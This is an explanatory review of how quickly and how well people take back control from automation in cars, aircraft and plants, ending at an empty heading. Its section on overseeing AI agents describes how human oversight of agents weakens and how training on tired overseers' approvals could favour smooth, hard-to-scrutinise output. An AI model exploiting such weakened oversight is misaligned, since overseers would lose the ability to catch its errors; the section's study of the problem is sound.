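# How long people need to take back control from automation, and whether they can at machine speed

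## What happens when a person takes back control

Many machines run for long stretches under automatic control while a person stands by. An autopilot flies an airliner through most of its cruise, and some cars can steer, accelerate and brake for themselves on a motorway. When the automation stops, fails or encounters a situation it wasn't designed for, the person has to switch from standing by to operating the machine. Human-factors researchers, who study how people work with machines, call this a takeover.

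A driver may be reading while the car drives itself at 70 mph when a tone signals that the driver must resume control. This signal is called a takeover request. Eriksson and Stanton simulated this situation, with nothing dangerous ahead, in *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles* (2017). Their 26 drivers took from 1.9 to 25.7 seconds to resume control, according to the University of Southampton's *‘Takeover time’ in driverless cars crucial to safety* (2017).

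In the seconds after a takeover tone sounds, a driver who has been reading has to notice it, look up, put down the book, and get their hands on the wheel and feet on the pedals. They also have to work out what the traffic is doing and why the request came, then choose whether to brake, steer or carry on. After first moving the controls, they make corrections until the car runs as steadily as it would have if they had been driving all along.

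### Overlapping stages and separate clocks

*Toward Computational Simulations of Behavior During Automated Driving Takeovers* (McDonald, Alambeigi and colleagues, 2019) divides a takeover into three strands that run in parallel, all starting at the request. In the physical strand, the hands and feet move into place and then act. In the visual strand, the eyes return to the road and then scan it. In the cognitive strand, the driver gets ready to think about driving, selects an action and afterwards judges how it went. Any strand can be the slowest. For example, a driver who is eating may decide what to do well before putting the food down.

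A driver can be holding the wheel, ready to steer, before looking at what is behind or alongside. In a 2013 simulator experiment by Gold and colleagues, drivers on average looked away from their other task after 0.5 seconds, had their hands on the wheel after 1.5 seconds and checked a mirror after about 3 seconds (summarised in *How much time do drivers need to obtain situation awareness?*, Lu, Coster and de Winter, 2017).

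This is why a single "reaction time" won't do. Five different clocks run during a takeover:

- Detection time runs from the start of a problem until a responsible person knows of it.
- Takeover time runs from the request to the person's first deliberate control input. If there is no request, it runs from the critical event.
- Recovery time is how long the person then needs to regain an adequate understanding of the situation.
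- Stabilisation time is how long it takes for control to become as steady as that of someone who had been in control throughout.
- The time budget belongs to the situation and not to the person. It runs from the request or event until the automation reaches its limit or harm occurs.

Suppose the reading driver's lane is blocked ahead, and the car will reach the obstacle in 10 seconds at its current speed. The car sounds the request as soon as its sensors detect the obstacle. The figures below are round numbers chosen to show how the time intervals relate, not measurements.

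| Seconds after the request | What happens | Clock that stops |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | The driver notices the tone | Detection time: 0.5 s |
| 1.5 | Hands reach the wheel | None |
| 3 | The driver presses the brake | Takeover time: 3 s |
| 8 | The driver understands the traffic well enough to choose a way past | Recovery time: 7.5 s, counted from detection |
| 10 | The car would have reached the obstacle at its original speed | Time budget: 10 s |
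| 25 | Steering and speed are steady again | Stabilisation time: 22 s, counted from the first input |

Between seconds 3 and 8, this driver is controlling the car without yet understanding the situation. A study that recorded only takeover time would report a prompt response with 7 seconds to spare.

Researchers disagree about when to start and stop the clock, so their numbers are harder to compare than they look. In *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2026) found two definitions of takeover time in the 100 articles they reviewed. Some experimenters stop the clock at the first sign of physical readiness, such as a hand on the wheel. Others wait for the first conscious input, usually defined as a steering angle above 2 degrees or a brake pedal pressed more than 10% of the way. Liang and colleagues prefer the conscious input, partly because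 the time to get hands and feet in place changes little between scenarios and may be close to reflex. Their preference seems right, since a hand on the wheel is weak evidence that the driver has made a decision.

It can be just as hard to say when take-over time starts. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) excluded 16 papers from its meta-analysis because drivers in those experiments had more than one cue to act on. In one of them, the obstacle was visible three seconds before the take-over request, so a driver could have responded before timing began.

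ISO's *Road vehicles — Human performance and state in the context of automated driving* (2020), a technical report from the international standards body, defines "driving recovery time" as takeover time plus the time needed to complete the manoeuvre. This differs from recovery time as defined above because it can be measured without testing what the driver understood.

### What the driver has to recover

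The understanding that a driver must regain is usually called situation awareness. The engineer Mica Endsley gave the standard definition in 1988, dividing it into three levels. Level 1 is perceiving the relevant things in one's surroundings, level 2 is comprehending what they mean, and level 3 is projecting what they will do next.

For the driver with the blocked lane, level 1 might be seeing a van in the mirror, one lane over. Level 2 is understanding that the van is going faster and closing the gap. Level 3 is predicting that the van will be alongside in a few seconds, so moving over now would put the car in its path. A quick glance in the mirror can give the driver level 1 without levels 2 or 3.

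Suppose the autopilot disconnects in cruise and the airspeed displays show different values. The crew of Air France flight 447 faced a situation like this in 2009. A pilot who sees the disagreement has reached level 1. Level 2 is understanding that the instruments have become unreliable and that the aircraft has probably not changed speed. Level 3 is foreseeing that the aircraft will keep flying safely if the pilots hold a normal nose angle and engine power, and what will happen if they pull the nose up instead. A pilot can have all the relevant facts on the panel and still not reach level 2.

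### How researchers measure it

Steering and braking do not directly show what a person has understood, so researchers have to measure it in other ways. The most widely used method is Endsley's Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique, or SAGAT. The experimenter freezes the simulator, blanks the screens and asks where the other vehicles were, what they were doing and what was about to happen. The score reflects how closely the answers match the true state of the simulation.

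Lu and colleagues used a similar method. Their 34 participants watched animated clips of motorway traffic lasting 1, 3, 7, 9, 12 or 20 seconds. After each clip, they placed the surrounding cars on a view from above and marked whether each was faster or slower than their own. A single freeze captures a person's awareness of the traffic at only one moment, so varying the clip length helps show how that awareness recovers over time. Comparing the errors at each length shows which parts of the traffic situation people grasp first.

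The main objection to freezing is that it tests memory. The screens are blank, so people can report only what they have retained and can put into words. *Situation awareness based on eye movements in relation to the task environment* (de Winter, Eisma and colleagues, 2018) lists this first among six problems, followed by the interruption itself, which may change how people perform when the task resumes. The paper cites an experiment by Gugerty in which people forgot information about traffic positions during the 14 seconds they took to report it. It also describes a planning exercise in which scores fell as the communication equipment improved, probably because people with good displays look up information when they need it instead of memorising it. In that case, a low score reflects sensible reliance on the display rather than poor awareness.

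Endsley replied that in her own 1995 tests, the delay and the interruption had only minor effects on scores. Other evidence on SAGAT is mixed. De Winter and colleagues cite a study of 41 pilots in which SAGAT scores correlated at 0.41 with how well they handled simulated in-flight emergencies, but also several studies of air traffic controllers and control-room operators that found little or no relation with performance. *Measuring Situation Awareness* (2026), a review of earlier reviews, rates SAGAT among the most thoroughly validated methods but notes that the supporting evidence may not be fully independent. In takeover studies, the memory problem probably leads researchers to underestimate what drivers know in the first seconds, when they have only glimpsed each vehicle.

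Gaze is the obvious alternative, because cameras can record it continuously without interrupting the task. De Winter and colleagues had 86 people watch six dials for about 10 minutes and press a key whenever a pointer crossed a threshold. Every 90 seconds the screen went blank and the participants wrote down the state of the dials. People who more often glanced at a dial while its pointer was crossing caught more of the crossings. The correlation was high across people (0.78) but modest across single crossings (0.31). Scores for the written answers were low and only weakly related to performance.

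That is a good result for gaze, but the task favoured it, because monitoring a dial is mostly a matter of looking at it at the right moment. A driver can look straight at a van and still misjudge its speed, so gaze is better evidence for level 1 than for levels 2 and 3. It also helps show what people check first. In the simulator study *The Dynamics of Attention across Automated and Manual Driving Modes* (2026), drivers looked increasingly at the speedometer during takeovers, which may have delayed their attention to the road. Some experimenters now combine methods. *Multidimensional Assessment of Takeover Performance in Conditionally Automated Driving* (2025) used questionnaires and eye movements across nine combinations of traffic density and distracting task.

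A third approach is to hide a hazard in the scene, such as a place from which a pedestrian could step out, and check whether the driver detects it. Lu and colleagues describe one such experiment by Samuel and colleagues, who gave drivers different amounts of warning and compared them with drivers who had been in control throughout. By this measure, a driver has regained "adequate" awareness when they spot the hazard as reliably as someone who never stopped driving. However, each hidden hazard tests awareness of only one part of the scene.

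### Who has to notice the problem

In the cases so far, a tone has alerted the driver to take over. Whether a driver gets such a warning depends partly on the car's level of automation, on a scale from 0 to 5 published by the engineering body SAE International. Only levels 2 and 3 matter much for takeovers. (These are unrelated to Endsley's levels of awareness.) At automation level 2, the car steers and controls its speed, but the driver must monitor the road and be ready to step in at once. At automation level 3, the car also monitors the road, so the driver may look away and read but must respond to a takeover request.

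At level 2, the automation can fail without warning. ISO gives the example of a car in a construction zone that follows invalid lane markings. No tone sounds because the system has not detected a problem, so how quickly the driver notices depends entirely on how closely they are watching. Even when a level 2 system does issue a takeover request, it may switch off immediately, while a level 3 system can keep driving for a set period.

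According to ISO, a level 3 system recognises all of its own limits and issues a request in time. McDonald and colleagues, summarising the same SAE scale, make an exception for failures of the automation itself. This exception is important because a level 3 driver is allowed to read and may have no reason to look up if a failure produces no request.

### The timing test

All of this leads to a simple test. Human re-entry works only if

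detection + recovery + decision + action ≤ time until harm becomes irreversible

Here decision is the time to choose a response, and action is the time to carry it out at the controls. Adding the terms assumes that they follow one another, and some of them overlap. Hands can travel to the wheel while the driver is still reading the traffic. On the three-strand picture, the driver can act once the slower of two things has finished, so the left-hand side becomes

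detection + the longer of (physical readiness) and (recovery + decision) + action

Overlap therefore saves time on the hands and feet, but it cannot remove the wait for understanding when understanding is the slowest part.

The right-hand side also needs care, because harm usually becomes unavoidable before it occurs. A car at 70 mph covers about 31 metres a second. Braking hard on a dry road, at 8 metres per second squared, it needs about 61 metres to stop, which it would cover in 2 seconds at 70 mph. The driver in the example above therefore has 8 seconds to start braking hard, not 10. If they did nothing until they understood the traffic at second 8, then took one more second to decide and act, they would be within the 10-second time budget but would still hit the obstacle at nearly 50 mph.

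The driver in the example avoids a crash by braking at second 3, before understanding much of the situation. Slowing down leaves more time before it is too late to act, and deciding to brake takes less knowledge than deciding to change lanes. So the test requires only enough recovery for the action in question. Braking early may require little more than seeing that the lane is blocked and that nobody is close behind, while swerving requires knowing about the van.

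The test also has to hold for the actual drivers, including the slow ones. Stanton advises designers to accommodate the full range of response times instead of the mean or median, according to the University of Southampton. A time budget equal to the median takeover time would be too short for about half of all drivers, even without considering what they had understood.

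## How supervising automation leaves people unprepared to act

How long a person needs to take over depends partly on their state beforehand. *Is drivers' situation awareness influenced by a highly automated driving scenario?* (Merat and Jamson, 2009) compared the same 39 drivers on two stretches of simulated road. They drove one stretch by hand. On the other, the car steered and kept its distance while they watched with their hands off the wheel and their feet off the pedals. Three times on each stretch, the car in front braked hard at a junction. A changing traffic light or a turning car gave the drivers about three seconds' warning. On average, they braked 0.4 seconds after the car in front when driving by hand and 1.9 seconds after it when supervising.

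Poor awareness doesn't explain all of that gap. A driver whose foot is off the pedals needs longer to reach the brake. The car also sounded an alarm when it could not slow down enough by itself, so some drivers may have chosen to wait for it. But the experimenters had told them to oversee the driving at all times and had warned them that the automation could only brake gently. Although drivers could see the hazard three seconds before the alarm, 20 of the 39 braked only after it sounded when the lights changed, and almost all did when a car pulled out from the left.

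### Why people lose track while they watch

Supervisors fall behind for three easily confused reasons. Their attention drifts when little happens, they check a machine less when they trust it, and they understand the situation less well when they aren't acting themselves.

Attention drifts even when people are trying hard. In *Ironies of Automation*, a paper on industrial plants, Bainbridge (1983) cites Mackworth's 1950 vigilance experiments as evidence that even a highly motivated person can effectively monitor a display where very little happens for only about half an hour. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) measured this drift in 16 airline pilots flying a Boeing 747-400 simulator. Roughly every two minutes, an experimenter asked what the pilot was thinking about. With the autopilot flying, the pilots were thinking about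 something other than the flight 20% of the time, compared with 11.7% when they steered by hand following a computer's cues and 6.9% when they flew from the basic instruments alone. The pilots knew that researchers were watching them, so the figure on an ordinary flight may well be higher.

In *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement*, Vasta and Biondi (2025) describe earlier findings on cars as mixed. Some studies found that drivers looked away from the road much more often with the automation on. Some found an unhealthy level of mental workload, while others found about the same level as in manual driving.

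Reduced checking, which researchers call complacency, can happen without any lapse of attention. A person who has checked a machine a thousand times and always found it right has good reason to check it less, even though it may be wrong the next time. Bainbridge expected operators to monitor automation poorly once it had worked acceptably for a long time. She doubted the usual remedy of making them keep a log, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Making the machine fail more often would keep operators alert, but they would then stop trusting it.

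The effect of not acting is harder to see, because it can occur even when someone watches closely and checks everything. In *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation* (1995), Endsley and Kiris gave people a navigation task with help from an expert system, a program that recommends or makes decisions in a specialist's place. They varied how much control people kept, then made the system fail. People with poorer situation awareness took longer to decide what to do after the failure, and the level of control they had kept strongly affected how much awareness they lost.

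A later re-analysis measured this with a rank correlation, which runs from −1 to 1. A value near −1 means that people did worse with almost every step up in automation. In this experiment the correlation was −0.84 for both performance after the failure and situation awareness. It was zero for the workload that participants reported, so it is hard to blame the loss on people having too much or too little to do. Endsley and Kiris thought the most likely cause was the shift from active to passive processing. Someone watching a program choose a route can take in the information without working out what it means for the choice, which they would have to do if they were choosing the route themselves.

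These causes call for different remedies. Shorter shifts should help with drifting attention, and accurate information about a system's limits should help with misplaced trust. Neither does much to prepare a supervisor who is attentive and sceptical but has no decisions to make.

### Bainbridge's argument

Bainbridge considered these problems together with the loss of skill. Her argument starts with a designer who regards the operator as unreliable and so automates as much as possible. The operator can be left with an arbitrary collection of tasks that the designer couldn't work out how to automate, along with the duty to watch the machine and take over if it goes wrong.

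Taking over requires skills that monitoring does not exercise. Experienced operators can move a plant smoothly to a new level of output with few adjustments, while inexperienced operators overshoot, correct and overshoot again. Physical skills fade without use, especially the fine judgement of how far and when to move a control, so an expert who has spent a long time monitoring may no longer be skilled at operating the plant. If that person takes over and the process starts to swing, they have to correct the swings as well as deal with the fault, and they can't easily tell whether the fault or their own clumsy correction caused the swings.

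Knowledge of the plant has the same weakness. People more easily recall what they use often, and they learn how a process works mainly by acting on it and seeing what happens. Bainbridge thought classroom teaching was a poor substitute because, without practical exercises, operators would not understand or remember most of it. The automated plants of 1983 relied on skills that operators had gained by running them by hand, and later generations of operators would never have gained those skills.

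Even a skilled operator needs a current picture of the process. That picture consists more of conclusions, such as how a temperature is about to change and which adjustment will be needed next, than of raw readings. It takes time to build, and operators who ran plants by hand sometimes came into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process. An operator who has to take over at once does not have that time and must act on very little information.

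Automation can also hide a developing fault. Suppose a tank has a slow leak and a controller keeps topping it up. The operator sees a normal level until water leaks out faster than the controller can add it. This is why Bainbridge wanted automatic systems to fail obviously.

Operators take over because something is wrong, so they need more skill than usual at a time when they have less. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful systems, which rarely need a person, may need the greatest investment in training people. She suggested letting operators control the plant by hand for a short time in every shift, or giving them simulator practice where manual control was ruled out. Operators at one plant she knew of seem to have wanted the practice, since they switched the process to manual on the night shift unless managers were present. Simulators can't reproduce faults that nobody has thought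 of, so at best they can prepare operators for these by teaching general ways of solving problems.

Bainbridge reasoned from existing studies of operators and did not test the whole argument in an experiment. Until the 1990s, few experiments tested one important part of it, the claim that people handle failures worse the more a system does for them.

### Does more automation make failures worse?

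In 2014 Onnasch, Wickens, Li and Manzey pooled 18 experiments that each compared at least two degrees of automation on the same task. The degree of automation is low if a system only gathers information, higher if it also interprets the information, and higher still if it also chooses an action and carries it out.

Few of the original papers reported the size of their effects, so the team worked with ranks. For each experiment, they ranked the conditions from least to most automated and the results from worst to best, then calculated how well the two rankings matched. They counted differences that were not statistically significant as ties. They then averaged the correlations across experiments.

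| What the experiments measured | Number of experiments | Average rank correlation with degree of automation |
|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation worked | 16 | +0.51 |
| Performance after it failed | 9 | −0.34 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 |
| Workload reported by participants | 12 | −0.24 |

So more automation went with better routine work and worse performance after a failure. Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues, in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect* (2020), call this the lumberjack effect, after the idea that taller trees fall harder. ("DOA" stands for degree of automation.)

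Of the nine individual experiments that tested people after a failure, five found that performance got worse with more automation, three found no relation, and one found the reverse. In the pooled data, participants in Endsley's own follow-up with Kaber, *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999), had better awareness with more automation (+0.60) and did about equally well after a failure whatever the degree of automation (+0.03). Ranks can show that people did worse, but not whether they were half a second slower or ten.

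The losses looked largest where a system went from interpreting information to selecting actions. In the experiments that crossed this boundary, the correlation with performance after failure was −0.90. This fits Endsley and Kiris's explanation well, because the person stops choosing at that point. However, only two of the six experiments that crossed the boundary appear to have tested people after a failure, so the correlation is much less reliable than it looks.

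The pooled results gave no sign that a medium degree of automation avoids the trade-off. Each step up in automation seemed to add some risk. Designers had hoped that a medium degree would keep people partly involved while still saving them work, an assumption Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch describe in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (2012).

A bigger worry is that 14 of the 18 experiments used students, and one of the other four used Air Force personnel who were new to the task. Jamieson and Skraaning had already questioned whether results like these could predict anything about a nuclear plant or an airliner. They thought complex systems differ from simple ones in kind, not just in degree, so laboratory results can't be scaled up to them.

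Jamieson and Skraaning (2020) then tested the idea on professionals in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*. Licensed nuclear control room crews worked in a full-scale simulator, where they tested the plant's pressure relief system either by hand or with a computer doing one of three amounts of the work. During each test, a valve failed to close. More automation did not make the crews worse at handling the failure, and their measured situation awareness went up.

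Wickens and colleagues replied that the study had not properly tested their claim, for five reasons:

- The valve failed, but the computer support did not. A good assistant that keeps working might well help people manage a broken valve.
- The awareness measure asked operators which plant readings were important. An operator can know that a valve's position matters without knowing whether the valve is open.
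- The crews themselves reported more out-of-the-loop problems with more automation, and this trend was statistically reliable.
- With only eight crews, the study might have missed a real difference.
- It did not measure routine performance, so it could not show a trade-off between routine work and failures.

Jamieson and Skraaning answered these points in *The Harder They Fall?* (2020) and kept their sceptical conclusion.

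The criticism of the awareness measure seems the strongest, because the surprising finding that awareness improved depends mostly on that measure. The point about the valve matters less in practice than in theory, because operators have to deal with broken equipment at least as much as with broken computers. It does mean that the two sides were partly studying different events. Eight crews are too few to show that more automation is harmless, but the critics had built their own case mostly on students. Wickens and colleagues accept that the question is still open for complex real work. The evidence so far supports the trade-off fairly well for newcomers doing simplified tasks, but its size for experts is unknown.

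### What fades in minutes and what fades over years

Most people in those experiments had only recently learned the task, so they had no long-practised skill to lose. The experiments mainly tested whether people lose awareness of a task over minutes or hours. Bainbridge's concern that experts become novices is about change over months or years, and testing it requires people who learned a job properly and then left most of it to a machine.

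An older experiment gives some idea of which skills airline pilots might lose while supervising automation. In 1971 Mengelkoch, Adams and Gainer trained pilots to fly on instruments, then retested them after four months without flying. The pilots had kept most of their ability to scan the instruments and move the controls, but had lost much more of their ability to remember procedures, calculate in their heads and work out where the aircraft was.

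Casner and colleagues wanted to know whether the same happens to pilots who keep flying while automation does much of the work. Their 16 pilots had an average of 17,844 flight hours, most of them in aircraft with a flight management computer, which follows a pre-entered route and tracks the aircraft's position along it. Only two said they at least sometimes practised with all the automation off, and none practised the older method of navigating by tuning radio beacons along the route.

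The pilots' handling was mostly sound. On the arrival leg, they missed 15% of their assigned speeds by more than 10 knots when flying from basic instruments, against 8% on autopilot, but the difference was not statistically significant. They did worse when they had to abandon a landing and climb away. Pilots who steered by hand but followed the computer's cues then missed 12 of 32 speed targets, compared with 2 of 32 without the cues.

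The pilots did much worse at navigation. Only one got through the arrival, approach and abandoned landing without a significant error. Three descended below the published minimum altitude, seven misjudged the point at which to abandon the landing, and six flew the wrong heading afterwards. All but one tuned the beacon correctly, so they hadn't forgotten how to use the radio equipment. They made the serious errors because they failed to check the chart, work out where they were and think ahead. Four pilots read an altitude from the chart, said it aloud and then didn't descend to it.

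The researchers also introduced faults after disabling the system that would normally have alerted the pilots. When the altimeter began to lag, every pilot remarked that something was wrong, but only 11 of the 16 visibly checked the other altimeters. The other five all strayed more than 300 feet from their assigned altitude. In the hardest test, the researchers blocked the system that feeds all the airspeed displays. All 16 pilots noticed a problem, but 15 followed the false reading until the control column shook to warn that the wings were close to losing lift. Eight pilots had no more than two of these warnings before they sorted the problem out, and the other eight had between 4 and 13.

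Pilots who said they practised for puzzling instrument readings did no better than other pilots. That may be because airlines rehearse only a few familiar failures, the limit of simulator training that Bainbridge described.

The researchers inferred a decline in these skills from what the pilots said about their original training and their lack of practice since. They had no earlier scores for the same pilots and no comparison group who had spent their careers flying without automation, so the study can't quite show that automation caused the decline.

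Pilots whose minds wandered more made more navigation errors (a correlation of 0.56) and triggered more stall warnings during the airspeed failure (0.76). Casner and colleagues suggest that pilots who habitually leave the flying to the automation have lost more skill. But the pilots whose minds wandered more may simply have been paying less attention that day. With 16 pilots and one session each, the two explanations are hard to tell apart.

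Lost awareness lengthens the recovery term in the timing test, but a person can regain awareness during a takeover by looking and thinking, if there is time. Lost skill makes a person slower to choose and carry out a response. Looking at the instruments for longer won't restore skill, so the person has to practice before the emergency.

### Overseeing AI agents

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, apply Bainbridge's argument to AI agents, programs that use language models to carry out tasks over many steps, such as writing and running code. The person using an agent usually also has to oversee it, by approving its actions and checking its work. They argue that "oversight degrades the overseer" by weakening the attention, judgement and expertise that the job requires.

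Mitchell and colleagues wrote a position paper, and its parts rest on different kinds of evidence. The most direct evidence is about how people check AI output now. They cite research by Dhanorkar and colleagues on experienced developers supervising coding agents. The developers tended to treat an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it would do, and to assume code was correct if it passed its tests. Other studies found that people take fluent writing or the presence of citations as signs of accuracy. These findings show that people take shortcuts, but not that the same people checked more carefully before they began using agents.

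Evidence of a decline is more indirect. Mitchell and colleagues point to studies of regular AI users that report fading skills, weaker critical thinking and less vigilance. These come closest to supporting the main claim, although using AI for one's own work is not the same as supervising an agent for months. Mitchell and colleagues also cite early brain-recording evidence that people writing essays with a language model showed reduced connectivity between brain regions. This measures brain activity during assisted writing, so it provides little evidence of how well people could later oversee an agent, or whether any effect lasts. Developers' accounts of boredom and of approving requests without paying much attention are good evidence of what the work feels like, but weaker evidence of how many errors they miss.

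The central claim, that supervising agents steadily makes people less able to supervise them, rests largely on analogy with pilots and plant operators, and it is uncertain how far that analogy holds. *GenAI as complete cognitive automation for untrained users at population scale* (2026), a commentary on human factors research, points out that the classic effects come from trained operators working in narrow domains. Many of these operators were students who had practised a laboratory task. The commentary calls it an open empirical question whether the effects persist, grow or change when untrained people use AI for almost anything.

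The problems of trust and passivity seem to carry over to supervising coding agents better than the problem of lost attention. Mackworth's observers lost attention because almost nothing happened, whereas a coding agent produces plans, files and requests for approval faster than anyone can read them. But a supervisor is likely to check an agent less when it has been right all week, and a developer who reads code instead of writing it has stopped making the choices that build understanding.

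Mitchell and colleagues also describe a feedback loop that had no counterpart in Bainbridge's plants. Developers often train AI systems on human approval. If tired overseers approve whatever reads smoothly, training could favour smooth, confident summaries that are even harder to scrutinise. This is plausible, but Mitchell and colleagues present it as a potential risk and report no experiment that shows the whole loop.

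They consider the objection that people will adapt to agents, as people did to search engines. They answer that a search engine returns results for a person to judge, while an agent takes actions that the person has to authorise as a plan unfolds. This difference makes the person's task harder, but it doesn't show whether people get better or worse at it with experience.

Mitchell and colleagues suggest planting known errors in an agent's output and recording whether the overseer catches them. An organisation could run this test over many months and give the same errors to similar people who still do most of the work themselves. If the overseers' catch rate fell and the other group's did not, that would be evidence of the decline that Mitchell and colleagues describe. The planted errors would have to be rare, or the overseers would learn to expect them and the test would no longer resemble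 the job.

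## How quickly drivers make their first response

A takeover begins with the driver's first deliberate input, such as pressing the brake or turning the wheel. Driving researchers have timed this input more often than any other part of a takeover. Zhang and colleagues pooled 129 studies from 2000 to 2018 in which drivers took over from automation at level 2 or higher. The studies had 4,556 participants and reported 520 mean takeover times, because most tested several conditions. The means ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds and averaged 2.72 seconds.

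The two ends of that range come from very different tasks. In one experiment at the fast end, drivers only had to brake when a red stop sign appeared, and they took 0.87 seconds on average. In the slowest experiment, the car counted down from 60 seconds, and drivers took over after 19.8 seconds on average.

The average of 2.72 seconds depends heavily on which conditions researchers chose to test, and they mostly chose urgent ones. In 60% of the conditions whose urgency Zhang's team could classify, a collision was no more than 8 seconds away or the experimenters had told drivers to react as fast as possible. The average also leaves out drivers who never responded, so it makes drivers' performance look somewhat better than it was.

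### What speeds drivers up or slows them down

The best evidence on causes comes from experiments that changed only one thing. Zhang and colleagues had 4 to 17 such studies for each comparison and averaged the differences in seconds, giving small and large studies equal weight.

| Comparison | Average change in mean takeover time |
|---|---|
| Longer time budget instead of a shorter one | +1.35 s |
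| Using a handheld device | +1.33 s |
| Eyes closed beforehand instead of staying alert* | +1.19 s |
| Other traffic instead of an empty road* | +0.49 s |
| Visual task with hands free instead of no task | +0.29 s |
| Being able to anticipate the request* | −0.54 s |
| A takeover request instead of none | −0.58 s |
| Second takeover instead of first | −1.00 s |
| Sound instead of a visual-only request* | −1.41 s |
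| Vibration instead of a visual-only request* | −1.41 s |

*Five or fewer studies.

Sound and vibration have the largest effects in the table, but the evidence for them is among the most limited. The direction of the effects is plausible, since a driver who is reading can miss a light on the dashboard. In *Analysis of Disengagements in Semi-Autonomous Vehicles* (Favaro, Eurich and colleagues, 2019), 40 drivers in a simulator received both a sound and an icon on the central screen when the automation switched off, and half said they never saw the icon. Refining an alert that drivers can already hear or feel seems to help little. Alerts that also indicated the hazard's location made almost no difference to takeover time, although they might still help drivers choose a better response.

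Handheld devices delay drivers more than mounted screens do, which is the most useful result for anyone writing rules about what drivers may do. A driver reading from a mounted screen loses about 0.3 seconds, while one holding a phone or tablet loses more than a second. In a separate experiment, Zhang and others found that moving the arms from the other task to the controls took longer than noticing and processing the request. They therefore recommended banning handheld tasks wherever a takeover might be urgent. Mental load had no clear effect on the first input. Drivers who are deep in thought start moving their hands and feet at about the same time as other drivers, but they may not understand the road as well.

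Drivers were one second faster at their second takeover than at their first. Because 92 of the 129 studies tested the same people under more than one condition, many of the pooled times probably come from people who had already done a takeover that day. An ordinary driver might go months between urgent takeovers, so these times are likely to be too short for ordinary driving.

Six studies comparing younger and older drivers, including one with average ages of 20 and 70, showed no consistent difference in how quickly they first responded. Older people are slower at simple reactions, but they may also be more cautious and take over promptly even when they don't have to. Older drivers were 0.7 seconds slower than younger ones in one experiment described by Liang and colleagues and about equally fast in another.

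### How the effects combine

The effects in the table can't simply be added up for a driver who is, say, holding a phone in heavy traffic. Zhang and colleagues also fitted a model to all 520 means. Leaving out the terms for random variation and missing data, it is

ln(mean takeover time) = 1.062 + 0.285 (level 3 or above) − 0.213 (sound) − 0.180 (vibration) + 0.098 (visual task) + 0.231 (handheld device) − 0.219 (medium urgency) − 0.466 (high urgency) + 0.182 (other road users)

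Each bracket equals 1 if its condition applies and 0 if it doesn't, and "ln" is the natural logarithm. Adding to the logarithm multiplies the time, so a handheld device, which adds 0.231, makes the time about 1.26 times as long.

One example is a driver in a level 3 car who is reading from a mounted screen when a tone sounds, and who has to act urgently with no other traffic to consider. For this driver, the terms add up to 0.766, which corresponds to 2.15 seconds. If the driver is holding the device instead, the time rises to 2.71 seconds. With low urgency, the times are 3.43 seconds with the device mounted and 4.32 seconds with it held. Holding the device therefore adds about 0.6 seconds when urgency is high and 0.9 seconds when it is low. Both differences are smaller than the 1.33 seconds from the direct comparisons, so the size of the effect is less certain than its direction.

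The model predicts a group's average response time, not an individual driver's. Average times still differed considerably between experiments that looked alike on every variable in the model. Driving speed, the loudness of the alert and tiredness may explain some of this difference, but many papers did not report them.

*Takeover performance evaluation using driving simulation* (Soares, Lobo and colleagues, 2021), a later review of 36 simulator papers, also found that takeover times rise with the time budget. It grouped experiments by overall design and found shorter times in simple experiments that used basic simulators and gave drivers no other task. Because these features tended to occur together, the grouping can't show which of them mattered. In the 129 studies, simulator quality made no significant difference.

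NRSO, a road safety observatory in Athens, describes Sekadakis and Yannis's newer review of 51 studies. They too found shorter takeover times with alerts and longer ones with larger time budgets, by about 1.8% per extra second. But contrary to the earlier meta-analysis, they found faster takeovers in heavier traffic, perhaps because it keeps drivers alert, and slower ones after urgent requests.

The earlier result on traffic seems more reliable because experiments that varied only the traffic support it. In one that Liang and colleagues describe, young drivers with no other task took 2.58 seconds in light traffic, 3.32 in medium traffic and 3.52 in heavy traffic. The reviews may disagree about urgency because they define it differently. A review that codes urgent-sounding requests may not match one that codes obstacles 5 seconds away.

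### Why drivers take longer when they have longer

A larger time budget makes drivers slower to respond, even though extra time doesn't change their reflexes. The table below shows this pattern in six experiments that Liang and colleagues list.

| Speed (km/h) | Time budgets tested (s) | Mean takeover times (s) |
|---|---|---|
| 120 | 5, 7 | 2.10, 2.89 |
| 72 | 4.5, 7.5 | 2.07, 1.91 |
| 110 | 4, 8 | 2.28, 2.80 |
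| 97 | 4, 7 | 1.75, 1.79 |
| 64 | 5, 8, 10 | 2.05, 2.45, 2.60 |
| 60 | 3, 7, 11, 15 | 2.07, 2.98, 3.47, 3.08 |

Drivers usually used only a small part of the extra time before acting. In the last experiment, a budget five times as long added one second to the average. A long budget doesn't necessarily make people slow. The drivers with the 60-second countdown took almost 20 seconds, but Wan and Wu recorded takeover times of roughly 2 to 3 seconds with budgets from 3 to 60 seconds.

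Zhang and colleagues explain the pattern with a distinction from Heikki Summala's review of braking in ordinary driving, between how fast people can respond and how fast they want to. A driver who has 5 seconds brakes, while one who has 15 can and should first check the mirrors, sit up properly and look at the traffic. A measured takeover time therefore reflects willingness as well as ability.

This explanation is probably right, but part of the pattern may come from how researchers count responses. If a car reaches an obstacle after 5 seconds, nobody can record a takeover time of 8 seconds. Anyone who would have needed that long either crashes or is left out of the average as a non-responder. Short time budgets therefore cut off the slow responders, which lowers the mean even if everyone else behaves the same. Researchers could separate the two explanations by publishing every driver's result,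 including the failures, instead of only means.

Average takeover times are easy to misread. Drivers who average 2 seconds with a 4-second budget may be rushing, so the average doesn't show that 4 seconds is comfortable. Those who average 8 seconds with a 30-second budget may not need all 8. Zhang's team concluded that designers shouldn't necessarily aim for short takeover times, and thought it more useful to give drivers more time through longer-range sensors or warnings passed between vehicles.

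### Letting the time budget vary

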